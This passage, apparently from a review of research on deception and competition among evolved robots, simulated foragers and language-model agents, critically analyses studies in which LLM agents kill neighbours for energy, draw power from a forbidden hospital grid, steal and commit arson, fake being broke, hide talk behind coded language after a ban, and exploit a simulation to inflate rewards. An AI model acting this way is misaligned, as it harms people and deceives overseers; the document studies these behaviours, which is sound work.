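The robots never completely stopped giving away the food's location. Mitri and colleagues say this happened because selection for concealment weakened as concealment spread. When blue light carries little information about where the food is, robots respond to it less, so a robot that lights up beside the food attracts fewer rivals and loses less. Mutations that restore the light then persist for longer. After 50 to 100 generations, mutation and selection roughly balanced, and the amount of information in the light stayed level.

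The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots responded more to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations. In a further experiment, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots lit up near food 8 per cent of the time, down from 12 per cent, as the explanation predicts.

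The light still revealed as much as before, because robots with fewer harmful mutations foraged better and gathered more densely at the food, which offset their reduced use of the light. Some of the remaining information therefore came from the crowd. A robot loses no points by turning off its light, but it would lose points if it stayed away from the food to hide its presence there.

Individual robots also differed widely from the averages. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Almost a third moved away from blue light instead of towards it.

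Lehman and colleagues mention, from a personal communication, another way that competing robots concealed food. Some still lit up after finding it but then drove behind the food source, where others could not see them. The paper gives no figures for this behaviour.

### When robots evolved honest signals

In an earlier experiment with nearly the same robots, the results depended heavily on who shared a group and how the researchers chose parents. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, formed colonies of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and bred from either the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations in 20 populations with working lights and 20 with the lights disabled.

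In three of the four combinations, colonies with lights collected more than colonies without them. The exception was unrelated robots chosen individually, the arrangement Mitri and colleagues later used. Those robots tended to light up far from the food, and their colonies did worse than colonies without lights. In 17 of the 20 populations, they still approached blue light.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots' attraction to blue light evolved first, while they were lighting up at random and blue light was concentrated around the food. Once robots were attracted to the light, lighting up elsewhere would have drawn competitors away from the food. The attraction weakened during the last 200 generations, much as Maynard Smith and Price expected opponents to start ignoring feigned rage once it became common.

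Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, found that closely related robots produced reliable signals and unrelated robots produced unreliable ones. The frequency of signalling was a poor predictor of reliability, so an observer who only counted signals could mistake a population that signals often for a cooperative one.

### A colony in which lying did not always pay

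Lying can also be a losing strategy. *Two-level evolution of foraging agent communities* (Alfonseca and de Lara, 2002) simulates ant-like agents that carry food back to a nest and can tell nestmates where they found it. One gene determines whether an agent gives the true location, an approximate one, a random one or a point on the opposite side of the map. Other genes control how readily an agent talks and how sceptical it is of what it hears.

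Each run began with one nest of 100 agents. A nest that is full and has enough food splits in two, and the agents in the two halves become hostile to each other. A nest with fewer than five agents disappears. After up to 50,000 steps, and in two cases 150,000, the 32 runs had three kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Runs | Average number of nests formed | Usual food supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying favoured | 16 | 6 | scarce |
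| Truth favoured | 10 | 35 | plentiful |
| Liars and truthful agents together | 6 | not reported | not reported |

*Ant colonies, real and virtual* (Alfonseca, 2020) later simplified the result to say that selection favours lying when there is one nest and truth when several compete. The original figures don't support such a sharp division, since the runs that favoured lying still formed six nests on average.

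Lying can spread inside a nest because a liar can end up with more life than an honest speaker. An agent's life gets 50 steps longer when it picks up a piece of food and another 50 when it delivers the food. A nestmate that accepts a tip gives the speaker 5 steps of its own life, whether or not the tip is true. If a true tip causes the speaker to miss even one piece that it would otherwise have collected, the speaker loses 100 steps to gain 5. A liar gains the same 5 and keeps the food source to itself.

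Alfonseca and de Lara argue that truthfulness spreads when nests compete. Agents in a truthful nest find food more efficiently, so the nest is more likely to survive and split, while nests full of liars tend to die out. Scepticism was low in truthful populations but varied widely in populations of liars, even though one might expect frequent lies to make agents more sceptical.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of competition between nests from the effect of the food supply. When food is plentiful, a speaker that shares one source can soon find another, so it loses less by being honest even if there are no other nests. The number of nests also depends partly on how the agents behave, because a truthful nest may gather more food and split more often. The program can limit the number of nests, and runs with plentiful food and only one nest would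 show whether abundance is enough to favour truth.

The researchers also discarded every run that ended before 10,000 steps. If liars caused some of those early failures, the remaining runs would make lying look more successful than it was.

The robots that concealed food and the agents that told the truth were grouped and bred differently. The researchers regrouped the robots at random in every generation, so a group could neither die out nor produce new groups, and a robot that helped its group mainly helped unrelated competitors. In the ant-like colonies, agents bred only within their nest and their offspring stayed there, at least until the nest split, so an honest agent's information could help its relatives, and a nest weakened by lies could disappear. The 2007 robot experiment suggests that either relatedness or selection between groups can be enough to favour useful signals, though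 Alfonseca and de Lara did not measure how closely related nestmates were.

### Whether "deceptive" is the right word

Ofria told Discover that, on meeting the test, his organisms "said, 'Let's play dead.'" National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* describes the robots of 2009 as becoming "more secretive". Taken literally, such phrases attribute intentions to short programs and to networks of 33 weights. Biologists often avoid this problem by defining deception through its effects. On one common version, a signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

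- The receiver responds as it would if something false were true.
- The sender benefits from that response.
- The sender's behaviour spread or persists because of that benefit.

The last two conditions exclude ordinary mistakes. In the simulated colonies, a truthful agent may remember a food source that has since run out and pass on the old location. Its nestmate then wastes a journey. The agent collects its 5 steps whether the location is right or wrong, so it gains nothing from the error.

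The 2007 robots that lit up away from the food were deceptive by this definition, if Floreano and colleagues are right about why the behaviour spread. The 2009 robots fit it less well, because most of them stayed dark beside the food, which withholds information without sending a false signal. "Information suppression" in the paper's title is therefore more accurate than "deceive" in the magazine's.

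The Avida organisms fit only if we count Ofria's filter as a receiver. The filter measured the organisms correctly, since they did copy slowly or not at all in the test. The mistake was assuming they would behave the same way elsewhere.

A common objection is that this functional definition omits what distinguishes deception in ordinary speech, which is trying to make someone believe something false. None of these agents represents what another agent believes, so critics can reasonably say the definition describes a different phenomenon under the same name. Defenders can reply that the definition is explicit and that experimenters can check its conditions but not an agent's motives.

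Blue light also has no fixed meaning. Among the identical robots bred by colony, 12 populations evolved to light up near food and 8 near poison. Most of those 8 also evolved to avoid the light, so it worked as an honest warning. The same flash near poison would mislead robots that had evolved to approach blue light. Whether a flash is misleading therefore depends on how the population responds to it, which can change during a run.

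The strongest practical reason to be cautious with intentional language is that it can suggest wrong predictions. After Ofria changed the test numbers, copying rates kept rising, probably because organisms that relied on recognising the old numbers began to fail while others that performed their tasks irregularly passed the tests and multiplied. No single organism needed to try both methods, but intentional language suggests that the organisms noticed the change and thought of another trick. If an experimenter blocks a planner's first trick, the planner may find another at once, but a population has to wait for a suitable mutation unless some of its members already carry one.

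"Sneaky" has the same drawback and is vaguer, since it doesn't distinguish a false signal from a withheld one. The idea that concealment is intentional is harder to dismiss for language models, because their output can include a reason for concealing something.

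## Language-model agents with limited energy or tokens

Unlike the evolved and trained agents described so far, a language model that takes another agent's food can generate an explanation for doing so. The stated reason may not be the cause of the action, since the model generates it the same way as any other text.

Language models also acquire their behaviour differently. The robots that revealed less about food evolved over many generations, and the players in Gathering learned over millions of steps. A language model acquires its habits before the simulation starts, through pre-training on vast amounts of mostly human writing and later tuning by its developer. Its weights usually stay fixed while the simulation runs. Only the text it receives changes, such as the prompt with the rules and possible actions, reports on its current situation, and its own notes. It can therefore attack on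 its first turn, without having gained anything from an attack before.

Attacks by language models are harder to interpret than attacks by trained foragers, which have probably been rewarded for attacking in their environment. A language model may have worked out that attacking is to its advantage, but it may also be continuing the kind of story in which starving people fight, or reacting to a word in the prompt. Experimenters can partly separate these causes by changing the wording without changing the payoffs.

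### Killing for energy on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents that compete for resources. The world is a 30-by-30 grid. An agent loses 1 unit of energy per step if it stays still and 2 if it moves. A piece of food gives it 50 units, reproducing uses 150, and an agent that runs out of energy dies.

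In Masumori and Ikegami's study, agents see a few squares around them and keep notes from the last three steps. They can send messages, give energy to a neighbour or attack. The researchers told the agents that they could attack others to kill them and take their energy, but did not tell them to survive or compete.

In one set of runs, agents lived with food for 1,000 steps and could reproduce only while their population was below 60. Only the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked. GPT-4o agents attacked occasionally and shared often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked more when they shared less. GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared.

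The limit of 60 gave agents a possible reason to kill even when food was plentiful, because each death opened a place for another agent's offspring. Agents in the small capped populations described earlier had the same incentive. Comparing attack rates at the limit with attack rates below it would show whether the agents responded to this incentive.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side, with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps. If it immediately kills its neighbour and takes its neighbour's 20 units, it lasts about 40, so the attack transfers survival time from one agent to the other without increasing the total.

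Both agents eventually die, but they couldn't have predicted this because food might have been just out of sight. The victim's energy would allow the attacker ten more moves to search for it. The prompt also contained no mention of risk to the attacker. In Hawk-Dove terms, the penalty for injury is zero, so a purely selfish agent should attack first.

The researchers ran the trials with their standard prompt and again with one added sentence, in which they told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

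| Model | Attacked, standard | Attacked, "game" | Shared, standard | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some agents announced what they were about to do. One wrote to its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

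Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but the figures fit six for each model and prompt. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which would also fit 12 or 18 trials, but the standard deviation for sharing suggests six. Claude Sonnet 4 shared an average of 0.333 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816. Six trials give those figures if the model shared twice in one trial and never in the other five. If it shared twice in each of two trials and never in ten others, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be about 0.78.

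GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials, and each Gemini model in three of six. With so few trials, some of the differences could easily be luck:

- If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were equally aggressive, a gap as large as five attacks against none would arise about 1.5 per cent of the time.
- A gap of three attacks against none, as between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, would arise about 18 per cent of the time.
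- If the added sentence made no difference to GPT-4o, a change as large as the one from five attacks to one would arise about 8 per cent of the time.

Zero attacks in six trials is also weak evidence about any single model, because a model that attacks in a third of all trials would make no attacks in six about 9 per cent of the time. But the five models that never attacked had 60 trials between them across the two prompts, which is good evidence that language models in 2025 did not generally kill a neighbour in this situation.

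### Whether this is a survival instinct

Masumori and Ikegami call their results the first empirical evidence for "genuine survival instincts" in language-model agents. They suggest that the models absorbed survival-oriented reasoning from human writing, where people constantly weigh risks and resources. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

The table gives little support to the last claim. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the stronger models tested and never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the standard prompt. GPT-4o attacked more than GPT-4o-mini, but that is one pair of models.

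The effect of the added sentence can be interpreted in two opposite ways. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o may have stopped attacking because it no longer took the threat to its existence seriously, which would make the original attacks a sign of real self-preservation. But the agents had the same energy and prospects under both prompts, so if one sentence about a game can remove most of the attacks, the agent may have been playing whatever part the prompt suggested. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash don't settle the question, because the researchers describe the model as giving up attacks under the standard prompt, the reverse of what their own figures show.

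Another experiment tested whether agents would carry out a task that threatened their survival. Agents had 20 steps to fetch a treasure to the north, and the prompt warned them that the only route crossed poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always followed the instruction when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed it, even when the path was poisoned.

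The models' behavior across both experiments is hard to explain by a single instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave its energy away when starving. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not attack, and they did not avoid the poison.

Refusing to enter the poison is also ambiguous. The three models that always entered it got only 6.7 squares north on average, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe path, so the poison apparently killed them on the way. An agent that predicts this has no reason to enter, even if its only goal is to reach the treasure.

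Masumori and Ikegami conclude that every model showed some form of survival-oriented behaviour. This broad claim is difficult to test because they count attacking, sharing and reproducing as different survival strategies, so almost anything an agent did would fit. They acknowledge that the behaviour could be sophisticated pattern matching instead of a goal the models have formed.

It is safer to conclude only that some models killed a neighbour for energy when the prompt offered this as an option, without any instruction to do so. The researchers tested whether the word "kill" was responsible and found similar behaviour with "eliminate" or just "attack". A stronger control would keep the energy numbers but make running out harmless. If GPT-4o attacked just as often, avoiding death could not be its reason.

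### Taking power that people need

Before these experiments, language-model studies of scarcity mostly looked at overuse. The best known is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test whether agents could sustain a shared resource. The agents often overused it, and communication did the most to help them cooperate. Newer models still overuse shared resources, at least when agents can't talk to each other, as in the *OpenSocialJax* orchards described earlier.

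In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) added a supply that agents were not supposed to touch. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one model try to survive for 13 turns, each using 1 unit of power per turn. An agent can draw 0.5 to 5 units at a time from a shared battery. It can also take 10 units from a forbidden grid, after being warned that the grid powers hospitals and homes and that using it directly harms people. Agents that meet at a discussion table can transfer power to one another.

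The simulation has three levels of supply. At the lowest, all agents survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery. At the medium and high levels, agents start with enough power to last all 13 turns, so an agent that uses the forbidden grid doesn't need it to survive.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models in 570 runs, or about 17 for each combination of model and supply level if they divided the runs evenly. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never used the forbidden grid, even when power was scarce, while others used it heavily even when they had plenty, up to 36 times in a single simulation. Using the grid 36 times yields 360 units, almost seven times the 52 that four agents need over 13 turns.

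Still, nearly half of the models broke the rule substantially more often when scarcity threatened their survival, much as players in Gathering fired more where apples were scarce. The players had learned this from rewards, while the language models already had whatever habits produced it before the experiment began. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B broke the rule often at every supply level, though how often also depended on the supply.

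In DECIDE-SIM, agents transferred almost no power to one another. Those that obeyed the rule survived only half the time, although Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that all of them could have survived by cooperating. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which shared energy in five of six trials on Masumori and Ikegami's grid, transferred almost none. One likely reason is that sharing was harder in DECIDE-SIM, where both agents first had to travel to the same table, while on the grid an agent could give energy to anyone nearby. If so, whether a model shares in one simulation is a poor predictor of whether it will share in another.

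Mohammadi and Yavari also gave agents an artificial conscience. A "cortisol" number rose when an agent used the forbidden grid, and an "endorphin" number rose when it cooperated. Once either number was high enough, the agent received a description of the corresponding feeling. This cut violations by up to 54 per cent and raised cooperation by more than 1,000 per cent. The second figure is so large because cooperation started close to zero. The conscience worked by adding text to what the agent read, so it may have acted as a well-timed reminder.

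### Ten agents in a town

DECIDE-SIM lasts 13 turns. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, published in May 2026, gives agents much more time to react to one another. It presents five simulated towns, each with ten agents who live there for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a single model for all ten agents, with a different model in each town, and the fifth mixed all four models.

The agents' energy drains constantly, and they die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with 3 credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. An agent can also steal everything another agent has, up to 10 credits, and run home, but the victim and anyone nearby know who did it.

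The results differed enormously between towns:

| Models in the town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| All four | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

These numbers come from one run per town, which Emergence AI chose as representative after running each configuration several times. The company reported that the details varied between runs but the general outcome did not. Its accompanying paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), therefore makes no statistical claims about which model is best. It also notes that most of the models were cheaper versions, not their developers' strongest.

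The company builds autonomous agents for businesses, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusions. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, argues from the results that no safeguards inside a model will be enough. He wants a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits. The experiment did not compare such a layer with ordinary safeguards in any of its five towns. The town without crimes had the same tools as the others, so the experiment provides more evidence about the choice of model than about the remedy.

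### What counted as a crime

Akkil and colleagues counted every successful punch, theft and arson, but not failed attempts, threats or lies. In the Gemini town, Verdict reports 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts. If these conflicts are the punches, 65 of the 683 crimes were thefts, or about a tenth. The proportion was similar in the mixed town, where a breakdown by agent lists 24 thefts among 237 violations.

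Most of the recorded crimes, such as fires and punches, therefore did not earn the credits that kept agents alive. They may have served another purpose, because the designers also gave each agent a score for influence. They told each agent in its prompt that it could restore this score by asserting dominance through physical acts such as punching, but also that physical violence was criminal.

The assigned roles encouraged conflict too. The designers told the "conflict mediator" to manufacture productive conflict, including through physical confrontations, and told the intelligence specialist to take what it could. The warnings against theft, violence and arson appeared beside the descriptions of those acts. The five articles of the town's founding constitution ban none of them.

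The roles and prompts don't explain the differences between models, because they were the same in every town. As with the beam in Gathering, the designers made the behaviour possible but did not decide how much of it there would be. But the count of 683 crimes does not measure how readily Gemini 3 Flash would turn to violence without such prompting.

The exact counts are also uncertain because some of them conflict. The company gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper's count of arsons by one agent, Flora, is 28 in one place and 56 in another. Such errors would not account for differences as large as those between the Gemini and Claude towns, but they might account for smaller ones.

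### Violence and survival

All ten agents survived in the most violent town, while every agent died in the GPT-5-mini town, which had only two crimes. An agent could die only by running out of energy or by a town vote, so a punch could kill at most indirectly. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they failed to do what was needed to stay alive. In the Grok town, theft may have hastened the collapse, since a robbed agent can't pay to recharge, but crime and starvation happened together and nobody separated their effects.

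The mixed town comes closest to testing whether aggressive agents displace peaceful ones. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91 per cent of the violations in the breakdown by agent, but Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, were apparently among the three survivors. Aggression did not guarantee survival in this run, but one run with two or three agents per model can't show much more.

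Akkil and colleagues suggest that the mixed town's crime count levelled off either because the behaviour had reached a natural limit or because the population had begun to restrain itself. A simpler explanation is that the town lost seven agents. Two agents committed so much of the crime that losing even one of them would make the count level off.

The researchers also propose that agents pick up the norms of those around them. Their evidence is that Claude agents committed no violations in their own town but three in the mixed one, where the two Claude agents took more than 8,000 actions. One of the two, Kade, committed all three violations. After Flora had burned down Kade's home and the shared library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

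Retaliation fits the details better than Emergence AI's explanation that a safe agent learned unsafe norms. As far as the record goes, Kade acted only against the agent that had attacked it. The all-Claude town couldn't reveal a tendency to retaliate because nobody there burned anyone's home. A better comparison would place a single arsonist in an otherwise all-Claude town.

The Grok agents' behaviour changed far more, with violations falling from 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the calmer agents around them. That may be right, since much of the violence in the Grok town came in chains of retaliation. On the first day, Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor punched back at once. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. But Gemini ran both Anchor and Flora in the mixed town,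 so the three remaining Grok agents also had a different mix of roles, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of roles from that of the surrounding agents.

### Pretending to be broke

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies about resources. Agents sent messages such as "0 CC, I will shut down, send me 1", where CC stands for credits, while they still had credits to spend. The town's ledger made these claims easy to check. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 lies in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town.

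Part of the difference comes from how long the agents lived. The ten Claude agents told about 1.2 confirmed lies per day over 15 days. The Grok agents told 4 in about four days, or one per day, with fewer of them alive as time went on. Counting messages also overstates the number of incidents, because a false claim sent to five neighbours counts as five. The 29 messages first flagged as deceptive in the Claude town, including 11 from declared experiments on how the town would respond to false claims, came from about six episodes.

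These claims of shortage are the clearest case in the town of agents using a false signal to get a shared resource. If a neighbour sends a credit, it is responding to a shortage that doesn't exist, and the agent that made the claim gains. An outdated balance could explain some of the claims, but not all. One Grok agent held about 15 credits and kept announcing that it was dying and needed one. It never used its credits to recharge, so it was misleading its neighbours while doing little for its own survival.

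Akkil and colleagues first searched for deception by having another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions. They could confirm only 12 of the 28 messages it flagged in the mixed town, and it had marked truthful complaints about real thefts and fires as fabrications. The confirmed counts are probably still too low, because subtle omissions are easy to miss. They also searched for hoarding but found none in any town, which they attribute to the method. The study therefore did not measure hoarding, the behaviour closest to over-harvesting in the orchards.

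### The September sequel

Emergence AI released a second version in September 2026 with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (Qubit, 2026) describes eight towns, one of them mixed. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports seven, perhaps leaving out the mixed one.

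Agents again needed credits to restore their energy. The system permanently deleted any agent that stayed at zero for 24 hours. The tool for paying other agents could also be set to steal from them. Agents stole from one another and set fire to a building. The Grok town again collapsed on the fourth day, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο*.

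The researchers also attacked the towns. On day 4 they began sending messages that promised free credits to agents that ran a piece of code. On day 10 they spread a false report that human lawmakers were planning to shut the towns down, and on day 13 they provided a tool for reading other agents' private diaries. These events make the sequel more useful for studying security, but they also make the effects of scarcity harder to isolate. If thefts rose after day 4, the cause could be a shortage of credits, the promises of free credits, or a loss of trust among the agents.

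Nitta told reporters that the company had expected more capable models to be safer but saw much more insidious behaviour. Comparing the two releases can't establish that greater capability caused this, because they differed in both their models and their events.

His company's main example of concealment concerns communication rather than resources. After a ban on contact with outsiders, agents in the Claude town reportedly stopped using the word "contact" and continued in coded language. The company also found more than 40 per cent of messages unintelligible in the Claude, Gemini and GPT towns, but any group that writes to itself for 16 days may develop jargon that outsiders can't follow, even if it has nothing to hide. Avoiding a single word just after a ban is more suspicious. Researchers could test for concealment by comparing how often agents use coded wording for banned and permitted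 topics, before and after each ban.

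## Rules and rewards that change how agents compete

The most obvious way to stop agents from removing one another is to take away their means of attack, but this can harm the shared supply. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, learners trained without a beam to attack rivals often ran out of apples. Other interventions change what an agent is rewarded for, which partners it trains with, or what feedback it gets.

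Many of these experiments use the orchard alongside a game called Cleanup, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues introduced in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five players collect apples from a field whose growth depends on a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows the growth, and above a certain level no apples grow. Each episode starts just above that level, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. A player loses no points for cleaning, but it isn't picking apples while it cleans, and everyone in the field benefits from its work. Cleanup therefore requires some agents to do work that mostly benefits others, rather than to hold back as they must in the orchard.

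### Penalties for unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues adjusted the learners' rewards with a formula that the economists E. Fehr and K. M. Schmidt had proposed for human behaviour. If agent i earns rᵢ in a group of N, its adjusted reward is:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all the other agents. The α term penalizes an agent for being behind, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead. Economists use the term "inequity aversion" for a dislike of both. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

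Suppose A has collected 10 apples and B has collected 4. With two agents, N − 1 is 1, so A's adjusted reward is 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.7 and B's is 4 − 5 × 6 = −26. B can close the gap faster by fining A than by collecting more apples. Players in these games have a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target when it hits. If B hits A, B has 3 points and A has −40. B is no longer behind, so if it has only the penalty for being behind, its adjusted reward rises from −26 to 3.

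A can reduce its own penalty only by picking fewer apples or helping B get more, because firing would put it further ahead. The penalty for being ahead discourages agents from taking more, and the penalty for being behind gives them a reason to punish.

The penalty for being ahead is only 0.05 per apple, so A gains 0.95 at first from another apple, but the penalty recurs at later steps. This is because players collect apples at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade over time. At each step, an agent's old total shrinks by a fixed factor and any new reward is added. If that factor were 0.95, an apple that put A further ahead would reduce A's reward by 0.05 at once, 0.0475 at the next step and so on. These penalties add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, which cancels the apple's whole value if we ignore discounting.

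In the orchard, giving all five agents the penalty for being ahead only slightly improved the total return, the number of apples eaten and sustainability. The penalty for being behind improved them much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others as they over-harvested, so they lost points immediately instead of much later, when the apples ran out. Effective policing did not develop when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty.

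Each policing hit destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, so the number of apples eaten overstates how successful these groups were.

In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead worked better. Two agents in each group of five cleaned consistently, which produced a large total return without heavy fines. The penalty for being behind did not help, probably because a fine can discourage eating without making cleaning more attractive.

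Both penalties have serious weaknesses. Agents with the penalty for being ahead are easy to exploit, and most of the group needs to have it before cooperation lasts. The penalty for being behind can lead agents to destroy a rival's resources without gaining anything themselves. In a side experiment, two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer agent's uncollected apples. Ordinary selfish learners didn't press it, but agents with the penalty for being behind did. The agents also needed to see everyone's running total, which competing programs might not reveal to one another.

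### Groups with mixed preferences

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) found in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* that giving every agent the same preference can create a new problem. They gave each agent a preferred balance between its own reward and the average reward of the others, expressed as an angle. At 0° the agent prefers to have all the reward itself, at 45° to have equal shares, and at 90° for the others to have everything. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between the preferred angle and the actual one.

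They trained populations of 30 agents in HarvestPatch, an orchard divided into patches, with five agents playing at a time. A patch recovers as long as one apple remains but dies if an agent takes the last one. All agents had the same angle in uniform populations, while the angles varied around an average in mixed ones.

| Population | Angle | Total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 |
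| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | 45° on average | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed | 75° on average | 1,168 | 0.76 |

The uniform altruists at 90° harvested the most apples but divided them very unequally. Because each agent preferred that others eat, most held back and a few specialised in collecting. The mixed populations with an average of 75° harvested about a quarter less but divided the apples much more evenly. In Cleanup, these mixed populations did better on both measures, with a total return of 1,939 against 564 for the altruists and equality of 0.87 against 0.41.

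McKee and colleagues also found that median returns in HarvestPatch were 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. This gap exaggerates the benefit of diversity, because the uniform group includes the altruists, most of whom collected little. At 45°, where both kinds of population exist, the difference in total return is small enough to be due to chance. Better evidence comes from comparisons among mixed populations, where a wider spread of angles went with a slightly higher median return when the average angle was high.

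In one mixed population studied closely, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch. They also kept farther from other agents, which reduces the pressure on any one patch.

Varied behaviour alone may not improve agents' rewards. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that agents in larger training populations behaved more differently from one another, with no detectable effect on their rewards in HarvestPatch. These agents differed because they learned separately, not because they were assigned different preferences, so the kind of differences between agents probably matters more than the number.

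### Feedback for programs that language models write

Researchers can also change the information used to revise a policy without changing the rewards. In March 2026, Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs to control ten agents in Gathering and Cleanup. Each model wrote a program, received feedback on the results and revised the program three times.

One version of the feedback contained the previous program and the average reward per agent. The other also included the four measures from Perolat and colleagues' orchard (efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace), with a short definition of each. In both versions, the model's instructions were to maximise the average reward.

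| Game and model | Efficiency, reward only | Efficiency, all measures | Equality, reward only | Equality, all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cleanup, Claude | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Equality can fall below zero here because cleaning costs a point in this version of Cleanup, so some agents end up with negative totals.

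The extra measures barely changed the total harvest in Gathering but raised it by 20 per cent for Claude and 54 per cent for Gemini in Cleanup. Gallego's explanation is that the average reward in Cleanup can be low because too few agents clean or because too many do, and the average alone can't show which. With too few cleaners, the apples stop growing and sustainability falls. With too many, the cleaners give up more reward than their work brings in while the harvesters take the apples, so equality falls. With the full feedback, the models wrote programs that sent more agents to clean as pollution rose.

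In Gathering, feedback that included the extra measures led to a program that assigned each apple to the nearest agent and never fired. A program written with feedback on reward alone also divided the map, but it wasted time chasing and shooting other agents.

The evidence for these effects is limited because Gallego ran each setting only three times and the results overlap. Gemini's efficiency in Cleanup ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward-only feedback and from 1.44 to 3.49 with all the measures. The measures' definitions may also have influenced the programs directly, since the definition of peace assigns a higher score to less aggression. A control that supplied the definitions without the numbers would separate their effects.

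Gallego found no sign that the models exploited flaws in the simulation during these runs. He then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for such flaws, and it produced five working attacks. The attacks worked because each program received the live simulation and could alter it. One attack made apples appear, which multiplied the attacker's reward by up to 59. It also raised the group's efficiency to 5.99, more than double the best average in the table for Cleanup, so anyone relying on the social measures would have mistaken the cheating for excellent cooperation.

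Another attack disabled all the rivals. Against rivals that only picked apples, it raised the attacker's reward from 17 to 103. Against rivals that also cleaned, the attacker got 103, compared with 104 without the attack, because nobody was left to clean, so displacing others is much less attractive when they maintain the supply.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

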